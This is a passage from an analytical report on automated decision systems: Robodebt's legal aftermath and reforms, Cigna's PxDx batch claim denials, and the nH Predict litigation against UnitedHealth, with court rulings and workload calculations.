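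A class action for the other recipients led to a settlement in 2020, which The New Daily valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of this value came from refunds and cancelled debts, which overlap with the totals the royal commission later reported. The judge who approved the settlement called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". After the commission published its evidence, the recipients' lawyers returned to court, alleging misfeasance in public office, a deliberate abuse of official power. The government settled that claim in 2025 at a cost of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Carney puts the combined cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

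### Sanctions and the corruption findings

The royal commission named individuals in a sealed chapter of its report, which it sent to several bodies that could investigate them. The Australian Public Service Commission handled the disciplinary cases. In 2024 it found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It publicly named only two, Campbell and her successor Renée Leon. Officials who had left the public service escaped penalties such as demotion and fines, which apply only to current employees. The royal commission had recommended changing the law so that the public service could make formal disciplinary declarations against former employees.

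The National Anti-Corruption Commission received the names of six people in July 2023. In June 2024 it announced that it would not investigate, essentially because an investigation would not add value in the public interest. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) examined that decision as part of an inquiry by the commission's Inspector. The commission reversed its decision and began investigating in April 2025, under a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

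The resulting report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by Campbell, Morrison, Musolino or Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. These findings rest on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had relied on admissions they made during its investigation, which prosecutors cannot legally use in a criminal trial. It considered that reasonable doubt would remain without those admissions.

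Reactions were often hostile. The Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026) objected that no minister had faced consequences. By September 2026 a parliamentary committee was examining aspects of the commission's performance. In a submission to the committee, *The case for abolishing the NACC* (2026), the economist Quiggin argued that the commission had achieved little and that Parliament should abolish or completely restructure it.

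### Which reforms have become law

The royal commission made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government counted 56 and accepted them all, some only in principle. The commission numbered only 56, so the one left out appears to be its unnumbered proposal to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. That proposal is directly relevant to Robodebt because a misleading Cabinet document stayed out of public view for years.

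Two recommendations dealt specifically with automated decisions. One was for a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would tell people when they use automation, give them a clear route to review, and open the underlying rules to independent experts. The other was for a public body to monitor and audit such systems. Neither the framework nor the body existed in law when the anti-corruption findings came out in March 2026. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

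Parliament has gone further in reforming appeals. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* records. Kyrou describes five changes in its founding legislation:

- The tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in the cases it hears and report them to ministers and agencies.
- A panel of senior members can take cases with wider significance, and other members must have regard to its decisions in similar cases.
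- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy.
- The Administrative Review Council returns, with power to investigate systemic problems.

Kyrou is confident that together these measures would stop a similar scheme in future. Had they been in force during Robodebt, he would like to think that the tribunal would have begun to address it by March 2017, and he considers it highly unlikely that the illegality would have escaped public scrutiny for so long. He concedes that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case, though the tribunal's president could meanwhile alert ministers and the Administrative Review Council. In May 2025 the council decided to inquire into the review provisions for social security.

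Carney is less optimistic about the reforms. He accepts that individuals again have adequate ways to correct a wrong decision, but argues that the reforms neglect the prevention of systemic harm and do little about its political and bureaucratic causes. His objection is persuasive because most of the new powers apply only after somebody has appealed. An audit of the averaging rule in 2015 could have found the error before any recipient did, and Australia had yet to create the body that would carry out such audits.

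Other reforms concern the earlier failures. The royal commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that officials have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. These changes make it harder for officials to conceal information, but still depend on them to supply it accurately.

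### What one inquiry can establish about other systems

Because the royal commission could read the emails in which officials decided not to appeal, it proved that an organisation can keep losing individual reviews, understand why, and protect the rule by accepting each loss. Appeal outcomes alone could not have proved this, since a recipient who won at the tribunal saw only a cancelled debt.

The investigation of Robodebt could not show how often warnings and outside oversight fail to stop such schemes. Australia investigated Robodebt because the scheme had already collapsed, and nobody has used the same powers on a comparable sample of schemes that worked or whose faults remained hidden. Even with compelled testimony, two inquiries reached different conclusions about what some of the same officials intended.

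Robodebt's central error was unusually easy to establish. The law required debts to be based on actual fortnightly income, and the scheme used one formula that plainly did not measure it, so a ruling against the formula had implications for every debt based on it. An insurer's judgement about whether a patient still needs nursing care depends much more on the individual, and one wrong denial does not prove that the next is wrong. The motives also differ, because Australian officials were trying to meet a government's budget targets, whereas an insurer may keep the money it does not pay out. A court would need an insurer's own records to find out whether the insurer also concedes individual appeals to protect a wider practice.

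## Cigna's PxDx: doctors signing denials in batches

Journalists were the first to publish records of how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reviews claims. On 25 March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which Cigna uses to check bills for cheap tests and treatments. They reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account, and two lawsuits over PxDx have yet to reach trial.

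### How PxDx handles a claim

PxDx applies only after the patient has had the treatment. The steps below combine the description on Cigna's public fact page with the accounts of former employees:

1. The treating doctor sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis that prompted it.
2. If the procedure is one of about 50 low-cost services, such as a vitamin D test or a chemical peel, software compares the diagnosis code with a list of those Cigna accepts for that service. For vitamin D tests the list has more than 200 codes.
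3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software groups the claim with other mismatches and sends the group to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the denials as a batch, and Cigna writes to the patient and the treating doctor that the service was not medically necessary.
6. The treating doctor can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code, or the patient or doctor can appeal.

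Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test to find the cause of a patient's pain. If the code for that kind of pain is not on the list, the software flags the claim, whatever the patient's medical record contains. Cigna says it will automatically pay a denied claim once the doctor resubmits it with an accepted code. So a test that a medical director has just declared unnecessary can become payable without anyone at Cigna looking at it again, though in some cases the new code will correct a clerical mistake.

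Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials amount to less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If the other 6% were all denied, Cigna would have processed about 5 million claims through PxDx in that period. No doctor takes part in the automatic payments, so the dispute is over what happens to the remaining claims.

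### What the documents and former staff showed

The reporters relied on internal spreadsheets and presentations, and on former Cigna employees, several of whom spoke anonymously. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, spoke on the record. Cigna recruited him in 2010 to look for savings, and he said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

Under the usual procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so for a cheap test it made more sense for Cigna to pay the bill. PxDx removed most of that cost because doctors did not open the patient's file. "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse," Muney said. He considered it inefficient for doctors to go through each denial, and said the system was meant to stop payment for unneeded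 or even harmful care.

A 2014 presentation recorded how Cigna considered adding an autonomic nervous system test to the PxDx list. The test can help detect nerve damage from diabetes, and Cigna was paying every claim for it. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, but would also create a "negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The expected saving was about $135 per denial, less than the few hundred dollars a conventional denial could cost, so the change would probably have lost money if a nurse and a doctor had reviewed each claim. The presentation is good evidence that Cigna expected to refuse bills it had been paying, but it does not establish that the patients needed the tests.

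One former Cigna doctor described the signing as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took 10 seconds. Two former Cigna doctors called the system unfair to patients and said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Some executives had wondered whether such fast denials were legal. A former official who helped conceive the programme said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it.

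Medical directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Former doctors told the reporters that these figures were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. In early 2022, one director handled 121,000 cases in two months, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If all three figures cover the same two months as the overall total of 300,000, as they appear to, these three directors signed most of those denials.

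The first of these directors had signed the denial sent to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then took the case to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently considered his records, so fuller information alone did not correct the decision in this case, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

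### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

The reported average implies very little total working time:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is two and a half working weeks for one person, shared among all the doctors who signed PxDx denials in those two months.

An average of 1.2 seconds a claim rules out individual review for nearly all the claims, even if the doctors stopped to read a few carefully. Spending five minutes on each of just 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the denials, would have taken the entire 100 hours. A doctor could also check a rule once and apply it to a batch of identical mismatches. At the average rate, a batch of 50 would get a full minute, which might be enough to confirm that the rule fitted, but the doctor wouldn't have examined any individual case. How many of the denials were wrong can't be determined from the average.

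Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides summarised their positions, but it did not offer another figure there. The monthly counts suggest an upper limit on the time per denial that does not depend on the disputed figure. A doctor who worked eight hours every weekday in January and February 2022 would have had about 330 hours, or just under ten seconds for each of the 121,000 denials, even if the doctor did nothing else. This calculation still assumes that the former doctors read the spreadsheet correctly.

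### Cigna's account

In its formal answer to the plaintiffs' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a press release, Cigna (2023) had described it as software that matches codes, not artificial intelligence. In computing, an algorithm is any defined procedure for getting from an input to a result, including looking up a code on a list. Cigna may be using the word only for statistical models. PxDx does seem to follow fixed rules, as Robodebt did.

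Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for high-volume, low-cost services, which is plausible for claims with matching codes. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not help develop PxDx, objected that Cigna had already been paying these claims and then stopped. The 2014 presentation supports his objection, at least for the nerve test.

According to Cigna's part of the joint report, medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna argues that they could work quickly because experts had already put the medical evidence into the policies. When it asked the court to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) also relied on ProPublica's article, which reported Muney's view that PxDx cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But Muney also told ProPublica that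 no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

Cigna also says that a PxDx denial cannot deprive anyone of care, because the patient has already been treated. In this respect, PxDx differs importantly from decisions that end care while a patient still needs it. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra, since doctors in its network should not bill them for a service it refuses to cover. Patients who see doctors outside the network have less protection, and Cigna acknowledged in the joint report that some of them may have received bills.

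Cigna says the savings from PxDx go to its clients, mainly employers and their staff, rather than to its own profits. This claim is more plausible for self-funded plans than for plans in which Cigna bears the risk. ProPublica reported in May 2023 that Cigna had not provided evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

The follow-up also listed four examples Cigna had given of errors or omissions in the original investigation. Cigna complained that the article described refused payments as denials of care, said that doctors had incentives to deny, implied that the company had kept billions in savings, and left the impression that PxDx covered all claims. ProPublica replied that the article had not said either of the first two things, had attributed the savings estimate to Muney, and had stated that PxDx did not handle every claim. None of the four examples concerned the 300,000 denials or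 the 1.2 seconds.

### PxDx and the five conditions for effective review

According to Cigna, medical directors had the authority to refuse a denial, because they approved it only if they agreed. The former doctors do not formally contradict this, but they describe a process in which nobody used that authority.

The directors had much less information. Even Cigna's own list of what they reviewed does not include the patient's medical record. A director with two codes and a policy can confirm that the codes do not match, but cannot tell whether the treating doctor had a good reason for the test or chose the wrong code. Robodebt staff who had only a yearly income total were in the same position.

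If the internal figures are right, PxDx most clearly fails the time condition. Reading a procedure, a diagnosis and a coverage policy separately for each claim would take longer than 1.2 seconds, and almost certainly longer than ten seconds.

There is less evidence on whether directors could disagree safely. The monthly spreadsheet would have shown which reviewers were slow, but it doesn't show that they were penalized, and Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims. The most direct allegation of pressure comes from Debby Day, a former medical director who reviewed individual cases flagged by nurses, not PxDx batches. Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported her claims that managers cared more about speed than about being right and that Cigna threatened to fire her. According to the blog Ethical Psychology (2024), Cigna replied that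 the productivity dashboard the reporters had obtained was inaccurate and that it was reassessing how it used the dashboard.

Judging the effect on outcomes requires the override rate, which here is the share of flagged claims that directors decided to pay. Cigna has published the share of claims that the software approves, but those claims never reach a director. In May 2023 the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked Cigna how many claims each medical director had denied through PxDx and how often patients appealed and won. She pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals. Those denials came before treatment and under a different kind of plan, so the appeal rates are a reason to ask for the PxDx figures but not a substitute for them.

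Cigna's main answer is that people can correct mistakes afterwards. Its medical directors will discuss a denial with the treating doctor, and Cigna says they overturn denials on appeal when they see evidence that the service was necessary. But an internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reviewed on appeal, though some doctors might resubmit the bill with a new code. If nobody appeals or resubmits, the only human review is the batch signature, which the available evidence suggests was nominal.

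The lawsuits over PxDx concern a promise that a medical director will make the decision. A defender of PxDx could argue that cases this simple and cheap don't need a doctor at all. That is a reasonable argument for automating the decision openly, but it is harder to reconcile with the promise. State rules raise the same difficulty. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if medical directors were truly rubber-stamping the software's output, they would struggle to meet the state's requirement to assess each case objectively and flexibly.

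### The ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Six patients brought the California case, which began in July 2023. They wanted to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. Most of their case rests on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefit plans. ERISA lets members sue for benefits a plan owes them. It also makes whoever administers a plan a fiduciary, who must follow the plan's terms and act in its members' interests. The patients sued on both grounds and added a claim under California's law on unfair business practices.

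Cigna asked the court to dismiss the whole case. When considering such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*.

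According to the complaint, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise, because even the plaintiffs alleged that doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. The judge assumed, in Cigna's favour, that the plans gave it wide discretion to interpret their terms, but still held that it could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because this conflicted with the plan's plain language. The fiduciary claim could therefore continue.

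He reached a similar conclusion under a California provision that allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The provision predates the state's recent statute on AI in these decisions. He reasoned that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that ERISA overrode the state claim, but federal law leaves states some power to regulate insurance. The judge found that the provision fell within that power because it prevents Californians from accepting a cheaper policy that lets someone or something other than a health professional decide whether care is medically necessary.

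The ruling did not find that any of this had happened. The 1.2-second figure came from the complaint, which took it from ProPublica, and Cigna had not yet had to prove or disprove it. Cigna could still win if the evidence shows that medical directors considered each claim. But whatever the facts turn out to be, the ruling means that a doctor's signature alone would not satisfy these plan terms.

The plaintiffs lost on several other points, including all six claims for unpaid benefits. The judge dismissed those claims because none of the plaintiffs had identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for example, cited Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasounds, but that is a guideline for assessing claims, not the plan itself. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but they chose not to. The remaining case is therefore about how Cigna made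 its decisions, and the plaintiffs can win it without proving that their plans covered the treatments. One remedy they want is an order requiring Cigna to change its process.

Three of the six original plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow, also lost their claims about PxDx. The judge could consider evidence on these claims because Cigna had challenged the plaintiffs' right to sue with a sworn declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. She stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. Cigna said that it had refused Kisting-Leung's ultrasounds as related to a service her plan did not cover, and had closed Thornhill's claim because it never received her medical records. The three plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary,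 so the judge found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not processed their bills.

Their mistake shows how little a patient may know about the way an insurer reached a decision. Cigna maintains that its letters give the specific reason for a denial and explain how to appeal. But a letter can name PxDx and a coverage policy without stating that no doctor opened the file. Randall Rentsch, another plaintiff, alleged that a 2016 letter mentioned PxDx but that he learned how Cigna used it only from the 2023 article. The judge held that his state-law claim was too late because of the letter, but allowed his fiduciary claim because such a letter did not prove that he actually knew of the alleged breach. Cigna has since denied sending him the letter.

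### Where the two cases stand

The number of plaintiffs has continued to shrink, from three in August 2025, when the *Joint Stipulation* (2025) still named Abdulhussein Abbas, to two a year later. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) named only Samantha Dababneh, whose claim concerned a vitamin D test, and Rentsch, who had injections for a pinched nerve. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. Trial is set for 30 November 2027.

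Before that, the judge has to decide whether the two plaintiffs may represent everyone in their position. They argue that Cigna applied one process to all these claims. Cigna replies that the denials differ too much to try together, since each service has its own policy, and some patients appealed or received bills while others did not. They could both be right, and much will depend on whether the judge gives more weight to the shared process or to the differences among the denials.

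In August 2026 both sides asked the judge to set deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs' brief on this question and January 2027 for Cigna's response. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs filed on that date. Their brief would be an early chance to test the spreadsheet figures against Cigna's own records and testimony.

The parallel case began in Connecticut on 2 November 2023, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Amy Snyder and her co-plaintiffs make similar allegations about PxDx under ERISA and state law. Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case too, calling ProPublica's article misleading. Both sides have been exchanging evidence since March 2024, and the case was still active in August 2026. The parties have agreed to use the same search terms for documents in both lawsuits and to question each Cigna witness only once. The two courts will therefore have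 largely the same evidence about what medical directors did before they signed.

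## nH Predict at UnitedHealth and Humana: a forecast ahead of the doctor's decision

Cigna uses PxDx to refuse bills for treatment patients have already had, but the lawsuits over nH Predict mostly come from older people who were still recovering in a nursing facility when their insurer stopped paying. The estate of Gene Lokken, who belonged to a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, says the company ended his coverage after about 19 days. The estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing in Minnesota, in a case that began in November 2023, and allege that a computer forecast took the place of doctors. A month later, another group of patients brought a similar case against Humana in Kentucky. Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true.

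naviHealth, the company that uses the forecast, manages the care of Medicare Advantage members after they leave hospital. It began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. It also works for other insurers, and the Kentucky plaintiffs describe it as Humana's contractor.

### What the forecast contains

The fullest description of the tool comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court brief with sworn declarations from naviHealth managers. For a patient in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, nH Predict estimates:

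- how long the patient will stay
- how much physical function the patient may regain
- how intensive the therapy will be
- how much help the patient will need from carers after discharge
- how likely the patient is to return to hospital
- where similar patients went when they left

The plaintiffs allege that the tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). naviHealth says the underlying data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

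An estimate like this can be accurate on average and still wrong for many individuals. Suppose half of a patient's closest matches stayed 10 days and the other half stayed 22. A forecast based on their average would be 16 days, which matches none of their stays.

Medicare covers a stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility. Someone who needs therapy only twice a week, or could have it at home, does not qualify. How long similar patients stayed is not part of this test. UnitedHealth has said in its formal responses to the plaintiffs that nH Predict is "not based on medical guidelines" and does not make coverage decisions. If staff did rely on it to end coverage, the first part of that statement would count against the company.

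Some past stays in the records may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying rather than because the patient recovered. If many did, the forecast will partly predict what insurers used to pay for, and following it would repeat those decisions. Neither company has published the data needed to check this.

### From admission to the notice

UnitedHealth's declarations describe the following process for a patient like Lokken:

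1. Before the patient enters the facility, a nurse or therapist at naviHealth reviews the request for prior authorization. This reviewer can approve it but cannot deny it, and refers doubtful cases to a medical director.
2. Once the patient is in the facility, a care coordinator follows the stay and helps plan the discharge. The coordinator uses nH Predict to anticipate when the patient may leave and what they will need at home.
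3. The coordinator sets dates for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary. nH Predict helps with this, though the coordinator is responsible for the schedule.
4. By each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director.
5. The medical director examines the patient's clinical information and decides whether coverage continues.
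6. If it does not, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which says when payment will end.

The patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare, but receives a detailed explanation of the decision only after appealing. Meanwhile, a patient whose own doctor thinks it is too soon to leave may have to choose between paying for the facility and going without the care.

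UnitedHealth has named the medical director who decided to issue Lokken's notice. The same doctor worked on the cases of two other plaintiffs. This answers whether a physician took part, but not what prompted the coordinator to refer Lokken's case or what the physician read before deciding.

### Two accounts of the same process

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs say that naviHealth calls the tool's outputs "recommendations" but uses them to dictate coverage. They allege that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the outputs. The plaintiffs also say that their own experiences were similar. Seven of the eight received some care before UnitedHealth ended coverage, in stays of about 8 to 19 days. But lawyers chose these plaintiffs, and the lengths of their stays prove little without the forecast for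 each one.

The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a target applied to each patient would not allow even one extra day. If the target applied to the average across many patients, some could stay longer than predicted as long as others left sooner. Even then, staff would have a reason to consider the forecast when deciding whether someone still needed care.

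UnitedHealth denies that the forecast determines coverage. According to its brief, only medical directors deny care, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". The company presents the tool as a planning aid. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will go home has time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find somewhere else for the patient to live. This is a sensible use, and patients could suffer without it. UnitedHealth also points out that Medicare requires facilities to assess patients periodically anyway.

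The brief states that doctors do not rely on nH Predict, citing a declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. Her sworn statement is slightly narrower. She swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors make these decisions. The cited paragraph does not contain the words "without relying on nH Predict" or mention whether medical directors see the forecast.

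Druga also said that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing facility care to a medical director. These referrals could lead to denials, and the practice overlapped with part of the period in which the plaintiffs lost coverage. Her declaration does not establish that the doctors read the reports or gave them any weight, but it does make it harder to claim that the whole time, the tool was used only for planning after admission.

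### How the forecast can matter when a doctor decides

Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director might examine every referred case honestly, without looking at the forecast, while the forecast still influenced which cases reached the director and when.

Suppose the tool predicts 14 days for one patient and 24 for another with the same needs, so their coordinators schedule the first reviews for days 12 and 22. On day 12, the first patient's coordinator is unsure whether daily therapy is still necessary and refers the case to a doctor. The doctor decides that it is not, and coverage ends. The second patient might have received the same decision on day 12, but that case was not reviewed until day 22. The doctor made a real decision about the first patient, but the forecast still helped determine how much care each patient got.

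The number of reviews matters too, because each is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. If these chances are independent, the risk over the whole stay is:

- With four reviews: 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%
- With nine reviews: 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

The 5% is invented, and a patient who passes one review may be more likely to pass the next. Still, the software's schedule can affect outcomes even if doctors do not defer to it, because each extra review is another chance for a doctor to make a mistake. If doctors never made mistakes, the extra reviews would cause only work and worry.

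Coordinators' incentives therefore matter, even though coordinators cannot deny care. If a manager judges them by how closely stays match the forecast, a coordinator who authorizes more days risks a poor evaluation, while one who refers the case leaves the decision to somebody else. The medical director sees cases that colleagues have already marked as doubtful, and may also lean towards the forecast if it is in the file.

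UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators do not make adverse decisions. It offered documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. Those documents would be useful evidence about the medical directors' decisions, but the alleged pressure falls mainly on the coordinators, who decide whether to refer a case to a medical director.

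### How much time the doctors may have

Staffing figures in UnitedHealth's filing allow a rough test of the doctors' workload. naviHealth has about 460 people reviewing prior authorizations and 1,500 coordinators following patients in facilities, a total the brief rounds to 2,000 care coordinators. It has about 122 full-time-equivalent medical directors, or one for every 16 of these staff.

The number of notices would allow a better estimate. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs figures on notices for its members in skilled nursing facilities from November 2019 to October 2025, but the filings discussed here contain no total. The table shows the effect of different referral rates, assuming that every medical director spends eight hours a day on referred cases and all staff work the same days.

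| Referrals per reviewer or coordinator each day | Cases per medical director each day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 32 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 80 | 6 minutes |

Training, meetings and calls with treating doctors would reduce these times, but they are still far longer than the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported for PxDx. The doctors would be down to ten seconds per case if each reviewer and coordinator referred about 180 patients a day, which is implausible for people who follow patients individually. The staffing figures therefore don't suggest batch signing. They also cannot show that the reviews were careful, since six minutes might be too short to read a long nursing record, though half an hour might be ample.

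Dividing the promised figures on notices by the number of doctors, 122, would underestimate each doctor's workload. The figures count only cases in which coverage ended, so they leave out referrals in which the doctor allowed more days. They also cover only UnitedHealth's members, while the doctors work for other insurers' plans as well.

### Why the remaining claims concern contracts

The Lokken plaintiffs brought seven claims. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all of them except breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which requires the parties to a contract to treat each other honestly. Most of the claims failed because the Medicare Act overrides many state laws that would otherwise apply to Medicare Advantage plans.

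Those two claims survived because the court can resolve them without deciding what care Medicare should have covered. Each plan gives its members an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the plan's terms. In its version, UnitedHealth promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The judge reasoned that the court would only have to compare the company's conduct with its own documents. He refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but confirmed in June 2025 that the claims were limited to breaches of these terms.

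The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory noted in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* that other federal appeals courts might not follow the precedent that applies in Minnesota. The approach may therefore not work everywhere.

UnitedHealth could argue that it kept the promise if a coordinator used the forecast to choose a review date and a doctor then assessed the patient independently. Nurses and therapists who coordinate care are arguably "clinical services staff", and the quoted words do not rule out software. The plaintiffs have a much stronger case if the forecast effectively determined the outcome before the doctor's review. In the Cigna case, the judge refused to treat a doctor's signature alone as the doctor's decision, but he was interpreting different plan terms.

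The plaintiffs also argue that UnitedHealth's promise of written reasons required it to give all the actual grounds for a denial, including any use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth replies that the plan promises a statement explaining the denial, and that Medicare regulates what the notices contain. The dispute matters because patients who don't know about a forecast cannot challenge it on appeal.

Because the case is about a broken promise, the plaintiffs measure their loss mainly by the price of the insurance. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. A court could accept this argument without finding that any particular patient needed more therapy.

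### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court rejected that plan in September 2025. The two sides kept arguing about the scope until Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on seven categories of evidence on 9 March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

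| Category | What UnitedHealth must provide | Refusal or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Procedures for assessing claims for skilled nursing care since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Nothing on rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, or on compliance with general medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of those involved | No data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines |
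| Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle claims for care after hospital, and on projected savings from such claims | No general figures on company value, revenue or profit |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI tools used for these claims | No internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | No disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
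| AI Review Board | Documents on the board's oversight of nH Predict, and the names of its members | None |
| Staff behind the notices | Names and contact details, going beyond the doctors who handled the plaintiffs' own cases | The judge took account of the thousands of employees involved |

The order also covers the period before July 2019 because the judge considered a change in UnitedHealth's practices relevant. She cited a Senate report's finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth. Earlier training materials and staff targets could help explain the increase. It would still be hard to isolate the forecast's effect by comparing denials before and after, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

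The records on incentives are the most relevant to the disagreement about coordinators, because they could confirm or contradict the reported 1% target and show whether anyone lost pay or a job for departing from the forecast. UnitedHealth had argued that disciplinary files were private and that collecting personnel records for its 2,300 current naviHealth clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours. Elkins agreed that the plaintiffs had not justified searching everyone's disciplinary records, but she found that the disciplinary records of the staff who make these recommendations were directly relevant.

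UnitedHealth's AI Review Board oversees such tools within the company. UnitedHealth first answered that it had no "Responsible AI Board", the name in the plaintiffs' request, but later acknowledged that the AI Review Board existed. The board's papers may show whether anyone examined the forecast's effect on denials, which a doctor working through individual cases would be unlikely to notice. The documents on projected savings could show what UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth. Expected savings would not by themselves prove that denials were improper, since ending care that patients no longer need also saves money.

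The judge considered the data and code irrelevant to the contract claims and refused to order their release. Without them, the plaintiffs can study how employees used the forecast but will find it harder to test whether the model predicted too few days for certain patients. She excluded the other types of hospital because Druga had sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this.

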